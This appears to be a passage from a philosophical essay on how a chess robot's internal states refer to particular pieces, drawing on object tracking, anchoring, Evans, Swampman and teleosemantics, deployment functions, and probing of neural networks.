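OpenChessRobot labels all 64 squares afresh from each picture. According to *An open-source reproducible chess robot for human-robot interaction research*, its recogniser does not use the previous position. Suppose someone covers the camera, swaps the white pawns on e4 and d2, and uncovers the camera. Before and after the swap, the program writes the fourth row of the board as 4P3, which means four empty squares, a white pawn and three empty squares. The stored position stays the same and is still correct, because there is still a white pawn on e4. The robot has stored that a pawn is on e4, but not which pawn it is.

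The position code does contain one trace of a particular piece's past, the right to castle. If the rook on h1 leaves and the rook from a1 later takes its place, the corner looks as it did at the start, but the code records that White can no longer castle on that side.

This rook is an item in the game, though, not a piece of wood. If a rook breaks and the players replace it with a spare, White can still castle. "This pawn" can also mean either the item in the game or the piece of wood. The exchange under the cover put a different piece of wood on e4, but one could say that the pawn *in the game* is still the one that came from e2. A robot has to watch the piece of wood to keep track of it, but it can keep track of the pawn in the game by following the moves from the starting position, as several chess robots do. OpenChessRobot also has a history of the moves, which it uses when a player asks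 it to explain the last one. Someone could work out from that history where the pawn on e4 came from.

### What a tracker stores

A *tracker* is a program that keeps a separate record for each object and matches the records to what the camera sees. For each new picture, a typical tracker does the following:

1. It detects the pieces in the picture.
2. It predicts where the object of each existing record should be by now, from its last position and speed.
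3. It compares records with detected pieces by distance, and often by appearance, and chooses the set of matches with the lowest total difference.
4. It updates the matched records and opens new ones for any pieces left over. It keeps unmatched records for a while, in case a hand is hiding the piece.

Each square of OpenChessRobot's board is 5 cm wide. If a player slides a pawn at 30 cm a second and the camera takes 30 pictures a second, the pawn moves only 1 cm between pictures, so the nearest match will almost always be the right one.

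This method fails when the pawns are exchanged under the cover. Suppose the tracker has record A for the pawn on e4 and record B for the pawn on d2. When the cover comes off, leaving both records where they were gives a total distance of 0, while exchanging them gives about 22 cm. The tracker therefore leaves them in place, and A now follows the pawn that B used to follow. If one pawn had a visible chip, the difference in appearance might outweigh the distance, and the tracker could match the records to the correct pawns.

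The exchange therefore causes a mistake in the tracker but not in the robot that relabels every square. This is a reason to think the tracker's records are about particular pawns.

### Counting identity switches

Researchers call this mistake an *identity switch*. To test a tracker, they usually film a scene, mark by hand which object is which in every picture, and compare the tracker's records with the marks. One common score, multiple object tracking accuracy, is

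1 − (missed objects + false detections + identity switches) / (total appearances of objects).

Suppose a tracker follows eight pawns through 100 pictures, which makes 800 appearances, and its only mistake is to exchange two records halfway through. That counts as two switches, one for each pawn, so the score is 1 − 2/800, or 99.75%, even though two of the eight records are wrong for the rest of the film.

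Another score, IDF1, reflects it better. It pairs each record with one object for the whole film, choosing the pairs that agree most often. In this example, six records agree with their pawns in all 100 pictures and the other two agree in only 50, so IDF1 is 700/800, or 87.5%.

If the exchange happens after ten pictures instead, IDF1 pairs each of the two records with the pawn it followed for the other 90 and counts the first ten as errors. But someone who thinks a record is about the pawn that gave rise to it would say the tracker was right for the first ten pictures and wrong for the other 90.

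The score cannot settle this, because the pairing is only a convention for comparing trackers. How the robot uses the record may be a better guide. Suppose a champion has signed one pawn underneath, where the camera can't see, and the robot has to hand that pawn to its owner after the game. If the record has switched to another pawn, the robot will hand over the wrong one, however long it has been following that one. But if the robot only has to avoid knocking over whatever is in front of its arm, it doesn't matter which pawn the record began with.

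### Following identical crosses

People can also follow several objects that look the same. Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, showed seven students ten white crosses on a screen. Between one and five crosses flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets. Then all ten moved at random for 7 to 15 seconds. At some point a solid square briefly replaced one cross, and the students had to press a key only if that cross was a target. They had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, and the experimenters discarded any trial in which a student looked away.

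The targets differed from the other crosses only in their histories, so nothing on the screen at the time of the flash showed which crosses were targets. The students still responded correctly to 97.9% of flashes on a target when following one cross and 85.6% when following five.

The observers might have tracked the targets by attending to each in turn, remembering its position, and later returning to the cross nearest that position. Pylyshyn and Storm designed another experiment to make that method fail. Eleven graduate students followed four targets among eight crosses, which moved faster and stayed closer together. To visit all four targets, attention had to travel an average of 34 degrees across the visual field, which would take 0.68 seconds at a typical estimated speed of 20 milliseconds per degree. In that time a target moved about 5 degrees, and another cross was always within 1.5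 degrees of it.

The students correctly identified 87.1% of the flashes on targets. A simulation of the one-at-a-time method at that speed scored 39.8%, even though it sometimes found a lost target again by luck. Following three targets and guessing about the fourth would have scored 78.6%. Pylyshyn and Storm concluded that people track several objects at once.

That conclusion is less certain than the students' performance. Pylyshyn and Storm also simulated attention that jumped instantly between targets, but they assumed that it spent 100 milliseconds on each one. Some psychologists have since argued that attention may need only about 33 milliseconds per target, in which case attending to the targets one at a time might explain the result. Either way, the students knew which crosses were the targets without being able to tell the crosses apart by appearance.

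Pylyshyn proposed that vision has a small number of pointers, which he called FINSTs, from "instantiation fingers". A pointer stays attached to an object as it moves. Like a pointer in a computer program, it gives access to the object but contains no information about what the object is or what it looks like. He thought vision has to assign pointers to objects before recognition, because we cannot see that one thing is inside another until we have picked out both. The experiments fit this theory but don't establish that the pointers contain no description of the objects, since the students might have relied on the crosses' positions.

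Anyone who counts the identity switch after the hidden exchange as the robot's mistake has to hold that record A can be about a pawn that no longer fits its description. A tracker relies on positions, so one could object that A refers only by description, to whatever pawn is nearest to where the tracker last detected one. But then A would be right about the new pawn after the exchange, and there would be no identity switch.

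### Keeping a symbol on the same object

A robot that plans in symbols has to keep each symbol connected to the right object. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000) named this the *anchoring* problem in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data* and divided it into three tasks. The robot must *find* an object to connect with the symbol, *track* the object while it is in view, and *reacquire* it after losing sight of it.

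Coradeschi and Loutfi, in *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, treat anchoring as the part of Harnad's symbol grounding problem that concerns symbols for particular physical objects, such as "cup-22", rather than general words such as "blue". They describe a robot that patrols corridors with a camera and an electronic nose. When it detects a green garbage can, it creates an *anchor*, which combines an arbitrary name, the latest camera data and an estimate of the can's properties. The robot then drives up to the can and adds its smell to the anchor.

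Two of the cans look alike, but the anchor for one of them includes a smell of ethanol. The smell stays in the anchor as the robot moves on and new pictures replace the old ones. The anchor therefore combines facts the robot learned about one can at different times, which a list of what is currently in view could not do.

Reacquiring an object is hardest when others look the same. Santore and Shapiro (2004), in *Identifying Perceptually Indistinguishable Objects*, studied how people manage it by having them move through a virtual suite of rooms that contained identical robots and glasses. People found the task easy in four situations:

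- they could see two of the objects at once, and so knew that there were two;
- they believed that only one object looked like that;
- the object could not move, so its location identified it;
- they had kept it in view the whole time.

A person was following a robot guide when it turned into a room on the left. An identical robot then came out of a room on the right, and the person asked, "How did he come up that way?" The person had made an identity switch, mistaking the second robot for the first. Someone watching the chessboard would make the same mistake about the exchanged pawns, so the tracker's mistake is not evidence that it cannot refer to one of them.

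### The bee I am chasing

In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) question whether a robot needs a lasting symbol for each object. Their program Pengi plays a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. A conventional program might use the symbols BEE-34 and BEE-35, which always refer to the same two bees. Agre and Chapman object that such programs assume the hard work of finding out which object is which has already been done. Telling objects apart would be easy if they all had bar codes, but it often takes some effort, as with suitcases at an airport.

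Pengi instead represents *the-bee-I-am-chasing*. This picks out a bee by its relation to the penguin and to what the penguin is doing, so it can apply to different bees at different times. *Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989) describes a related program, Blockhead, which copies stacks of lettered blocks by moving five markers around an image. When Blockhead needs a block with an "e", it can use any such block, and it doesn't record which one it used. Chapman acknowledges that Blockhead's vision was unrealistic, because the program read the blocks directly from the simulation's data.

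In chess, it mostly doesn't matter which piece of wood serves as a given pawn. A robot that represents *the-pawn-I-am-about-to-take* can direct its arm at one piece, and if someone swaps that pawn with another before the gripper closes, the representation applies to the new one and the robot has made no mistake. The representation refers to a particular pawn for as long as the pawn has that role, but the robot couldn't use it to return the signed pawn to its owner.

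### Knowing which pawn it is

The British philosopher Gareth Evans thought that referring to a particular object in thought is harder than any of this. Evans, whose view Sainsbury (2025) examines in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, started from *Russell's Principle*, that we can think about an object only if we know which object it is. He took this to mean that we must be able to distinguish it from everything else, for instance by perceiving it, being able to recognise it, or knowing a fact true only of it.

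For a physical object such as a statue, Evans thought that what fundamentally distinguishes it at a given time is its kind and its place. Someone who thinks of a statue as "this" must therefore know what it would be for the following to be true:

this = the statue at place *p* at time *t*.

OpenChessRobot has something like the right-hand side of this equation. It stores a kind, "white pawn", and a place, e4, and it has computed where e4 is relative to its arm. But it has nothing to put on the left-hand side, because it keeps no lasting record of a particular pawn that would let it find that pawn again on another square. A tracker has both sides. It is less clear that a tracker *knows* what it would be for record A to be the pawn on e4, even if it can check by comparing A with what is on that square. Evans admitted that he couldn't give a general account of such knowledge, so it is hard to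 say what the check lacks.

A much weaker requirement is that the thinker receive information from the object. Evans called this the *Photograph Model*. A photograph can be of one particular pawn even if nobody can tell from it which of the eight it shows. On this view, each label that OpenChessRobot produces is about the pawn in the picture. After the hidden exchange, the new label is about the new pawn. Neither label is wrong, because neither represents the two pawns as the same.

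Evans's counterexample is a blindfolded person who points in a direction where several people are standing and says something about "that person". The words may refer to whoever is there, but he suggests that the speaker is not thinking of anyone in particular. We could put a robot in a similar position by sending it a picture from one of ten boards without saying which one. Its label would be linked to one pawn, but the robot would have no information about where to reach. It therefore couldn't act on the pawn, though the label might still be about that pawn.

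Sainsbury argues that Evans demands too much. A reader can think about a book's author without knowing where the author was at any time. Students who first hear the name "David Hume" in a lecture can use it to refer to him, but on Evans's view some of them cannot think about the man they are referring to. Grush's *Understanding Evans* quotes Tyler Burge, who also finds the requirements far from self-evident.

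The lecture is a poor model for a robot with aboutness of its own, because the students borrow their reference from other speakers. Sainsbury's discussion of perception is more helpful. He uses Michael Tye's example of a moth that is invisible against tree bark until it moves. Perception then singles out the moth before the viewer knows anything else about it. This suggests a requirement between the other two, that the system must separate the object from its surroundings and be able to keep track of it. A tracker can meet that requirement without knowing anything in Evans's sense.

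| Design | Link to one piece of wood | Lasting record of it | Evans's demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabels every square | While the piece is in the picture | None | Has its kind and place, but no record to connect with them |
| Follows the moves | Only to whatever stands on the square | Only of the piece in the game | Could use a fact such as "began on e2" |
| Represents roles, like Pengi | While the piece has the role | Only while the role lasts | Can locate the piece now, but not identify it later |
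| Tracks each piece | Yes | Until an identity switch | Has both sides of the equation, if a program can know what it means |

Engineers could add a tracker to the hand-coded or the label-trained robot, but they would then be choosing what counts as the same pawn. Training would not favor a tracker in the reward-trained robot if its rewards never depended on which pawn it moved. A trainer could make the rewards depend on this by tapping one of the eight pawns, shuffling them in view of the camera, and rewarding the robot only for picking up the tapped one, a task close to Pylyshyn and Storm's. On Millikan's theory, the resulting state could be about a pawn that the robot had never seen in training, just as a bee's dance can be about a new patch of flowers.

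### After a capture

When OpenChessRobot captures a pawn, it first takes the pawn off the board and then moves its own piece. The next position contains one fewer letter. Someone could infer from this that a pawn is missing, but none of the robot's states is about the captured pawn any more.

In Coradeschi and Loutfi's system, an anchor can persist while its object is out of sight. Each anchor has a "life" value, which falls whenever the robot fails to detect the object where it expected to. When the value reaches zero, the program deletes the anchor. Suppose the value starts at 1 and falls by 0.2 with each failed look, and the robot looks once a second. A pawn hidden behind a player's hand for two seconds keeps its anchor, with a value of 0.6, but a captured pawn loses its anchor after five seconds. If the captured pawn later returns, the robot will create a new anchor and treat the pawn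 as a new object.

Coradeschi and Loutfi say that it isn't clear when a system should delete an anchor, and suggest a long-term memory for old ones. The robot could keep a record there of the pawn it took from e4 on move 12. If that pawn is now in a box with five others, the robot has a description that fits only one of them but can't pick it out. Sainsbury holds that knowing that exactly one thing fits a description is not the same as knowing which thing it is. A defender of the information link can say that the record is still about that pawn because it came from that pawn, just as a person can remember one twin even if she can no longer tell the twins apart. If the robot had also stored where it put the pawn, and nobody had moved the pawn since, the robot could go back and pick up the right one.

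When a pawn reaches the far end of the board, players often replace it with a queen captured earlier. In the game this is a new queen, so a robot that tracks only the game should open a new record for it, but a robot that tracks the physical pieces should reuse the old record.

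## Whether the robot's history matters

A tracker's record can be about a captured pawn because it came from that pawn. The duplicate robot plays as well as its trained twin, but it has no past that could have produced its records. If content depends on selection or learning, none of the duplicate's signals seems to be about the knight it is picking up. Many philosophers think this is a good reason to reject historical theories of content.

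### Swampman

The example comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who in 1987 imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. His body breaks down into its elements, and by coincidence other molecules form an exact replica of him. The replica, which Davidson called Swampman, moves into his house, greets his friends and seems to write articles on philosophy. Nobody notices a difference. Davidson nevertheless held that Swampman recognises nobody, because he has never met anyone, and that he means nothing by the sounds he makes. Davidson thought this could change once Swampman has had time to build up a causal history with the things around him.

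If the duplicate robot forms in the middle of its twin's game, it will have a record of taking a pawn from e4 on move 12. It has never taken a pawn, and no pawn caused the record, so it is easy to accept that the record doesn't refer to one. It is harder to decide whether the duplicate's knight label is about knights in general, because the duplicate responds to every knight exactly as its twin does.

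### Copying weights on purpose

Accidental duplicates don't turn up in practice, but engineers often copy trained networks. Suppose a company trains one robot and copies its weights into a hundred others. The copies were never trained, but historical theories can treat them like the original because their weights also result from what worked in training. Similarly, a heart has the function of pumping from its first beat because of what earlier hearts did.

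Papineau (2001), in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, describes a technician who builds a silicon implant that restores a patient's ability to form certain beliefs. The technician's own beliefs and desires give the implant a history of a sort. A replica that forms overnight from stray molecules in the laboratory has no such history, but a patient who received it by mistake would have no reason to complain.

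The contrast is starker for software. A trained network with a million 16-bit weights takes up 16 million bits. A program that wrote bits at random would have about one chance in 10 to the power 4.8 million of producing the same file. If it did, no test could tell the two files apart, yet on a historical theory only the trained one would give a robot signals about knights.

If engineers noticed that the robot with the chance file played well and copied the file for that reason, the copies would have a history of selection, but the first robot still would not. This sounds odd, but the usual historical definition of function has the same consequence in biology. A useful mutation has no function in the first animal that carries it, and acquires one in descendants that have it because it helped their ancestors.

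### What the duplicate lacks, according to Millikan

Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, considers whether Swampman's current dispositions to respond to things could determine the content of his thoughts if his history cannot. He would respond to a mechanical rabbit as he does to a real one, and he would fail to recognise Davidson's wife in a good disguise, so we have to specify which possible encounters count. If we count encounters with everything that exists, what he means by "apple" could depend on whether a distant planet grows fruit that looks like apples. We could instead count only encounters in normal conditions, but then we would have to say what is normal for Swampman, who has never been in any conditions before.

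The duplicate robot raises the same difficulty. Its knight label responds to knights, to badly lit bishops and to photographs of knights. We can pick out the conditions in which training shaped its twin's response, but the duplicate has no training history, so a well-lit board is no more normal for it than a dark one. Millikan concludes that Swampman's organs work neither properly nor improperly, and that he therefore thinks neither truly nor falsely. By the same reasoning, the duplicate makes no mistake when it labels a bishop a knight.

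This argument is strong but not a proof. Millikan challenges her opponents to state a principle that selects the right encounters without mentioning history, and shows that several candidates fail. Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory gives the duplicate's label the same content as its twin's without using history, but it ran into a similar problem about which imagined changes to allow.

Millikan's other argument concerns what she calls *real kinds*, groups whose members resemble each other for a reason, so that people can learn about the rest by studying a few. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherit their bodies from common ancestors. Nothing comparable connects Swampman with people in general, so she holds that human psychology does not apply to him. She allows that he and Davidson belong to a narrower kind, made up of things with exactly their inner structure.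 This concession matters more for robots than for people, because an engineer who has two networks with identical weights will normally treat them as the same network.

### Papineau's comparison with water

Papineau argues that defenders of historical theories need not worry about Swampman. He compares their claim with the discovery that water is H2O. People first identified water as the clear, tasteless liquid that we can drink, and chemists found that the liquid with those properties is H2O. We can imagine a desert traveller gladly drinking some other liquid, XYZ, that has all the same properties, but this is no evidence that water isn't H2O. Similarly, people identify beliefs by the part they play in a person's life, and Papineau claims that the states that actually play this part have histories of selection. The Swampman case shows only that other states could have played this part.

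A student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked Papineau whether it would be all right to eat swamp-people if they had no beliefs or plans. Papineau thought it would be wrong, and concluded that we care about the part a state plays, not its history. He adds that his theory doesn't require him to deny that imaginary swamp-people have beliefs. That depends on whether "belief", applied to an imaginary world, refers to the kind of state that plays the part of belief in our world or to whatever plays that part in the imaginary one.

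But he admits that *actual* swamp-people would be a threat. A few might count as exceptions, but many would show that beliefs are not states with histories of selection. Peters (2014) argues in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* that the objection does not need a fictitious creature.

Small networks provide cases that are close to real ones. The simplified network that told knights from bishops had one weight for the outline of a horse's head and one for the light. It gets all four of its photographs right whenever the outline weight is positive and larger in size than the light weight. If an engineer sets both weights at random in the same way, with positive and negative values equally likely, the outline weight will be larger in size half the time and positive in half of those cases, so about one untrained network in four will work. If she tests a hundred and keeps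 the ones that work, she has selected them. But if she installs an untested network that happens to work, its output will guide the robot just as a trained network's would, even though the network has no history of success.

Papineau could reply that the signal for the outline still came from training, or treat such networks as exceptions. The second reply is reasonable for now, because a network with millions of weights almost never works by luck.

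Critics also question the comparison with water. Being H2O explains why water is clear and boils at 100 °C, but they argue that the robot's training history can't explain its present behaviour, because the duplicate behaves the same way without that history. Defenders answer that training history explains why networks with very different weights end up with states that respond to knights from many angles and guide the arm accordingly. They say this would be an astonishing coincidence if training had not favoured such states.

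### Two laboratories and a blind trial

Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, uses Swampman as an *illustration* of how scientific explanations work. He accepts that Swampman cannot serve as an *example* of a creature with representations, because that is the point in dispute. Suppose a student believes that quantum mechanics depends on conscious observers. A teacher could ask her to imagine a physics laboratory that pops into existence in a universe without consciousness. Quantum mechanics would explain the results there just as well, so its explanations don't depend on consciousness. The universe can be imaginary and still illustrate this, just as researchers could learn what makes frogs and toads snap by showing them cardboard dummies instead of prey.

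Richmond then imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling the scientists which is which. Both groups test memory, scan brains and build models that include representations. One group's models predict Swampman's behaviour as well as the other group's models predict Davidson's. Richmond concludes that such explanations don't rely on a history of selection. If the scientific role of representation determines what representation is, history is not part of its definition.

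He limits this to explanations of how a system does things such as navigating or remembering, and agrees that only history can explain how a brain evolved. In the robot version, both laboratories would find the internal state for knights, switch it on artificially, and see the gripper prepare to lift a knight.

Assuming that the robot was trained on chess would help the second laboratory's scientists decide where to look. Papineau makes a similar point about a bicycle now used as a spinning wheel, whose quirks are easier to understand if one knows what it was built for. But scientists who knew the truth about the duplicate would probably still succeed, given more time. Richmond's argument is less secure about error. Both laboratories would report that the label was *wrong* about a bishop, and Millikan can still ask what makes it wrong and not merely unusual. Richmond holds that scientists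 can describe success without mentioning selection, for example as reaching a place more often than chance would predict, but the scientists have then chosen the standard themselves.

### When the duplicate starts to learn

Historical theorists who count learning as well as evolution, including Shea, can accept that the duplicate acquires content once feedback begins to shape its behavior. Suppose that its network gives a certain knight a probability of 0.99. The error is 0.01, and the training rule used earlier changes each weight by only 0.005. Feedback barely changes the network because its settings were already right by luck. A defender can say that the settings now persist partly because they succeed, since failure would have changed them. Content might then appear within a few moves, though a duplicate with frozen weights would never acquire it through learning.

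Richmond replies that we can send Swampman to the laboratory sooner, before he has learned anything. He also asks what a long history contributes if a few minutes of learning can replace it without any visible difference. Shea could answer the second point, because learning and evolution could be alternative ways of acquiring the same kind of function. The first point is harder to answer, because Swampman would already be as competent on his first move as on his tenth.

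### A sentence written in gas

In *Teleosemantics & Swampman* (2025), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski distinguishes two senses of "optimised" in the earlier formula that a symbol means what it has been optimised to reflect. Something is *historically optimised* if some process, such as evolution or training, made it fit its purpose. It is *structurally optimised* if we can predict its features well by supposing that it fits a purpose, whatever its origin. The trained robot is optimised in both senses, while the duplicate is only structurally optimised.

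Demski thinks that a theory of meaning can use either sense, though each has a drawback. On the historical version, Swampman's thoughts refer to nothing when he first appears. Demski is mostly willing to accept this, because the case requires a miracle and seems unimportant for AI safety. He also suggests that Swampman's brain would soon begin to optimise his thoughts as he looked around, which resembles Shea's position.

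On the structural version, Swampman's thoughts refer from the start, but so do some patterns that arise by chance. Gas atoms pass through so many arrangements that somewhere in the universe they will briefly spell "1+1=2", and Demski accepts that this would mean something. He grants that random motion explains gas in general better than any purpose does, but argues that supposing a meaningful message explains that one patch at that one moment very well. He isn't sure that we should judge the patch in isolation. If we judged it along with the gas around it, the structural version would be easier to defend.

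James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the post, wants to avoid saying that the gas means anything. He argues that a state has content if one mechanism produces it and another uses it in the right way, even if no selection process fitted the two together. The gas has neither mechanism, but Swampman and the duplicate robot have both. In the robot, the network produces labels, and the chess engine and the arm use them. His view matches most people's judgement of the gas and Swampman.

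Diacoumis concedes that a state may have several consumers, and that without history it is unclear which one determines the state's content. In the duplicate, the engine needs the label to match the piece's role in the game, but the arm may need it to match only the piece's height. For the trained twin, we could ask which successes shaped the label.

### Content from present use

The 2026 conference paper *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* offers a standard that depends on what people use a system for. "Etiological" functions are those that come from a thing's causal history, as in Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of language models. The alternative is a *deployment function*, which the paper defines in two steps:

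- a system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that;
- a component has the deployment function of doing whatever contributes to the function of the system.

A component can have a function even if the engineers don't know what it does. Roman concrete lasts in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but the minerals still had the function of forming them, because that is how they helped the concrete last. Likewise, a state deep in the robot's network could have the function of indicating knights before anyone had found it. If it then occurred in response to a bishop, it would misrepresent the bishop as a knight.

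The paper's main argument is that this suits *interpretability research*, the study of what happens inside trained networks. Researchers usually want to predict and fix failures in the tasks people now use a system for, and those tasks may differ from what training stabilised.

On this proposal, the duplicate's label is about knights as soon as someone uses the robot to play chess. If the robot played alone in a workshop that nobody knew about, the label would have no content. The proposal is therefore a good account of derived aboutness, and attractive to engineers, but it cannot explain how a robot's labels could be about anything independently of its makers and users.

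### A toy sorter in the chess robot

Suppose a toy factory trains a network to pick out plastic horses from other plastic animals. The network has two inputs. The first is 1 if the object has a horse's head, the second is 1 if it has a long tail, and each is −1 otherwise. After training, the weights are 2 for the head and 1 for the tail. Engineers then install the network unchanged in a chess robot and write a program that records a knight whenever the network outputs "horse".

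A wooden knight has a horse's head and no tail, so its score is 2 − 1 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. The network detects knights, but it gives plastic horses a higher probability. If the engineers keep training it on correct answers from the game record, the difference shrinks.

| Object on the square | Probability of "horse" on the first day | After corrections on three knights and three bishops, in turn |
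|---|---|---|
| Plastic horse | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Knight | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Bishop | 0.05 | 0.04 |

On the first day, the signal's deployment function is to indicate knights, so it is right about a wooden knight and wrong about a plastic horse that a child has left on g1. On Millikan's approach, its content depends on what had to be present for the factory's sorter to succeed, so it means "toy horse" and is false every time it helps the robot make a legal move. A false signal can still be useful, just as a clock that is always an hour fast is useful to someone who knows about the error. Even then, the letter N that the program stores can mean "knight", since the engineers wrote the program for chess. On Neander's approach, the signal is about a shape, roughly "horse-headed thing", and is right about both objects.

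The signal's meaning after a year depends on what happened during that year. If the network stayed frozen and nobody checked it, it gains no new function on a historical theory. If the operators regularly compared it with other networks and kept it because it was best at finding knights, they selected it for finding knights. Its signal could then come to mean "knight" even if none of its weights changed. For philosophers who count only recent selection, a network that nobody checked might have lost its old function without gaining a new one.

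If the network kept learning, the tail weight would shrink towards zero, because no chess piece has a tail. By then the knights on the board would have shaped the signal, so on Millikan's approach it would mean "knight", as it does on the deployment view. Neander could still hold that the signal is about a horse-headed shape, and so applies correctly to the plastic horse.

### What each side wants content to explain

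The two sides disagree about the first day largely because they want content to explain different things. An operator who asks why the robot tried to move a plastic horse to f3 needs to know how the robot uses the signal now, and "it took the toy for a knight" is a good answer. Richmond and defenders of the deployment view want to answer questions like this. Someone who asks why the network is less sure of a real knight than of a toy needs to know about the factory. Historical theorists also want to explain why the signal exists and how it could be wrong even if no operator had a purpose for it.

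The first kind of explanation applies to the duplicate from its opening move. We can say the arm went to g1 because the network detected a knight there, and predict what would have happened if the square had been empty. But if we ask why the robot has a state that responds to knights, the answer doesn't involve knights until feedback from real pieces has helped keep that state in place.

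## Whether the network uses an inner model of the board

If we say that the arm went to g1 because the network detected a knight there, we assume that some state inside the robot stands for the knight. Some roboticists and philosophers doubt that a robot needs such states, or that calling them representations explains anything. If they are right, there is no content for theories based on training, goals or consciousness to explain. Experiments can settle part of this dispute, because researchers can read a network's internal activity, change it, and see whether the robot acts differently.

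### Looking again instead of remembering

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that robots do better without a central model of their surroundings, because the world itself is always up to date. His laboratory at MIT built Herbert, a robot that collected empty drinks cans. Herbert had no map or list of objects, so it had no record to correct if someone moved a can. Its arm started to reach when its wheels stopped, and its hand closed when something broke a beam of light between the fingers.

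Parts of a chess robot could work without an inner model of the board. A gripper, for example, could find the top of a knight by touch. But to choose a good move, the robot has to compare positions it can't look at, because they aren't on the board yet and may never be. OpenChessRobot stores the position as a line of text and lets Stockfish try out moves on its own copy. We know this because programmers wrote it that way. The reward-trained robot's network was shaped by training, so it might contain something like a board or only a large set of habits linking pictures to movements.

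The philosopher William Ramsey distinguishes *relays* from *stand-ins* in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). A relay passes an effect along, as a gun's firing pin does when someone pulls the trigger. The pin's function is to respond reliably to the trigger, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger. A map is a stand-in because a traveller can work out a route on it instead of on the ground. By this standard, the label on g1 in OpenChessRobot looks like a relay between the camera and the stored position, and the stored position is a stand-in.

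Ramsey's example is awkward for teleosemantics as well as for accounts based on correlation alone. A firing pin that slips forward by itself has malfunctioned, but we wouldn't say that it falsely reported a pull on the trigger. So having the function of responding to something doesn't seem to be enough for misrepresentation. A teleosemanticist can reply that the pin has only one effect, whereas the knight label leads to different movements depending on the other pieces and the state of the game. That seems to be a real difference, but the reply concedes that whether a state represents something depends on how the system uses it as well as on its function.

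### Covariation without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin raise a more general objection in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). They accept that internal states covary with things outside, as tree rings do with years, but deny that covariation amounts to content, because only content can be true or false. They think selection can explain why an animal's responses are directed at certain things, but not how those responses come to have content. In their view, content begins with shared human practices such as language.

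Shea's theory contains the best reply. If the robot succeeds when an internal state matches the board and fails when it doesn't, the match helps explain the success, and a mismatched state is incorrect in a way that helps explain the failure. Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, objects that Shea compares explanations that mention representation with too weak a rival, bare lists of causes and effects, which nobody would expect to explain why a rat takes a detour to its food. She thinks the serious rival is dynamical systems theory, which describes mathematically how brain, body and surroundings change together. Her objection is fair, but a dynamical description of Stockfish would still have to include quantities that vary with positions not yet on the board, and these would look very much like stand-ins for those positions.

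Schweizer, in *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem*, would drop the question. He starts from an argument he attributes to the philosopher Franz Brentano: minds have aboutness, natural science cannot explain aboutness, and so natural science cannot explain minds. Most cognitive scientists reject the conclusion because they think natural science can explain aboutness. Schweizer agrees with Brentano that it can't, but denies that minds have aboutness. He allows that a thermostat's metal strip "represents" the temperature if this is a convenient way to describe a correlation, but he denies that there is any further fact about what the strip is about. He says the same of people, and holds that consciousness gives us only the impression that our thoughts have some special aboutness.

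Schweizer argues mainly from logic. He agrees with Searle that a computation depends only on the shapes of symbols, and adds that any set of symbols has many interpretations. Gödel, for instance, reinterpreted statements about numbers as statements about proofs, and nothing in the formal system ruled this out. Stockfish would likewise run the same way if its symbols stood for something other than chess pieces. Fodor and Millikan can accept all this, because they think a symbol's content depends on its causes or history, not on the computation alone. Schweizer replies that every such theory has fallen far short. That is a reason for pessimism, but it doesn't show that the next theory will fail. His convenient descriptions also aren't entirely a matter of choice, because someone could be wrong about which internal states the robot's movements depend on.

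### Information, use and error

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria in 2023 for deciding whether a pattern of activity in a network represents something. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out and criticises them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) was written about language, but the criteria fit the chess robot:

- *information*: the activity carries information about whether a knight is on g1;
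- *use*: the robot uses that information to do its task;
- *misrepresentation*: the activity can occur when there is no knight on g1, and this would help explain why the robot then fails.

*Representation in large language models* rejects the last criterion because neither a correct nor an incorrect representation explains anything on its own. For example, a robot with the right position in memory still fails if its gripper is broken. That is true, but without the criterion, a gun's firing pin would count as a representation, because its position carries information about the trigger and makes the gun fire.

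Information cannot replace the other two, since swapping the names "knight" and "bishop" in the program would not change the amount of information. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who puts on glasses that flip the image. The wearer loses no information about where an object is, but will reach left for one on the right.

### Reading the activity and changing it

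Researchers test for these features in five steps:

1. They run the network on many positions and record its activity in one layer, together with the true board.
2. They train a *probe*, a small separate program, to predict what stands on each square from the recorded activity alone.
3. They test the probe on new positions and compare it with a control.
4. They alter the activity so that the probe's answer changes, and let the rest of the network continue from there.
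5. They check whether the network's next move suits the altered board.

The control matters because a probe can succeed even if the network hasn't worked out the board. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) uses the data-processing inequality to argue that a language network's internal activity contains the same amount of information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. A list of chess moves also determines the position, so a powerful probe could recover the moves from the activity, learn the rules during its own training, and work out the board by itself. Safeguards include using a very simple probe, training the same probe on an untrained network for comparison, and measuring how much the activity adds to a baseline, as *Conditional probing* (2021) does.

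To see how the alteration works, suppose that one layer has three signals, with values 2, 1 and −1, and that a probe for "knight on g1" subtracts the last signal from the first. The score is 3, which gives a probability of 0.95 under the formula used earlier. Engineers then lower the first signal by 3 and raise the last by 3. The score becomes −3 and the probability 0.05, although the knight is still in front of the camera. If the robot then tries to slide its rook from h1 to g1, which would be legal only if g1 were empty, it is acting on a false position. As a control, the engineers can instead change the middle signal by 4.2. This change is equally large overall, but it does not affect the probe's score and should not produce the rook move.

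The rook's move is better evidence of an inner model of the board than a failure to move the knight. If altering a state changes what happens next, the system uses that state, but the state may be only a relay, like a firing pin that makes a gun fire when pushed forward. If a change to g1 alters what a piece on another square can do, the network is treating the squares as parts of one board.

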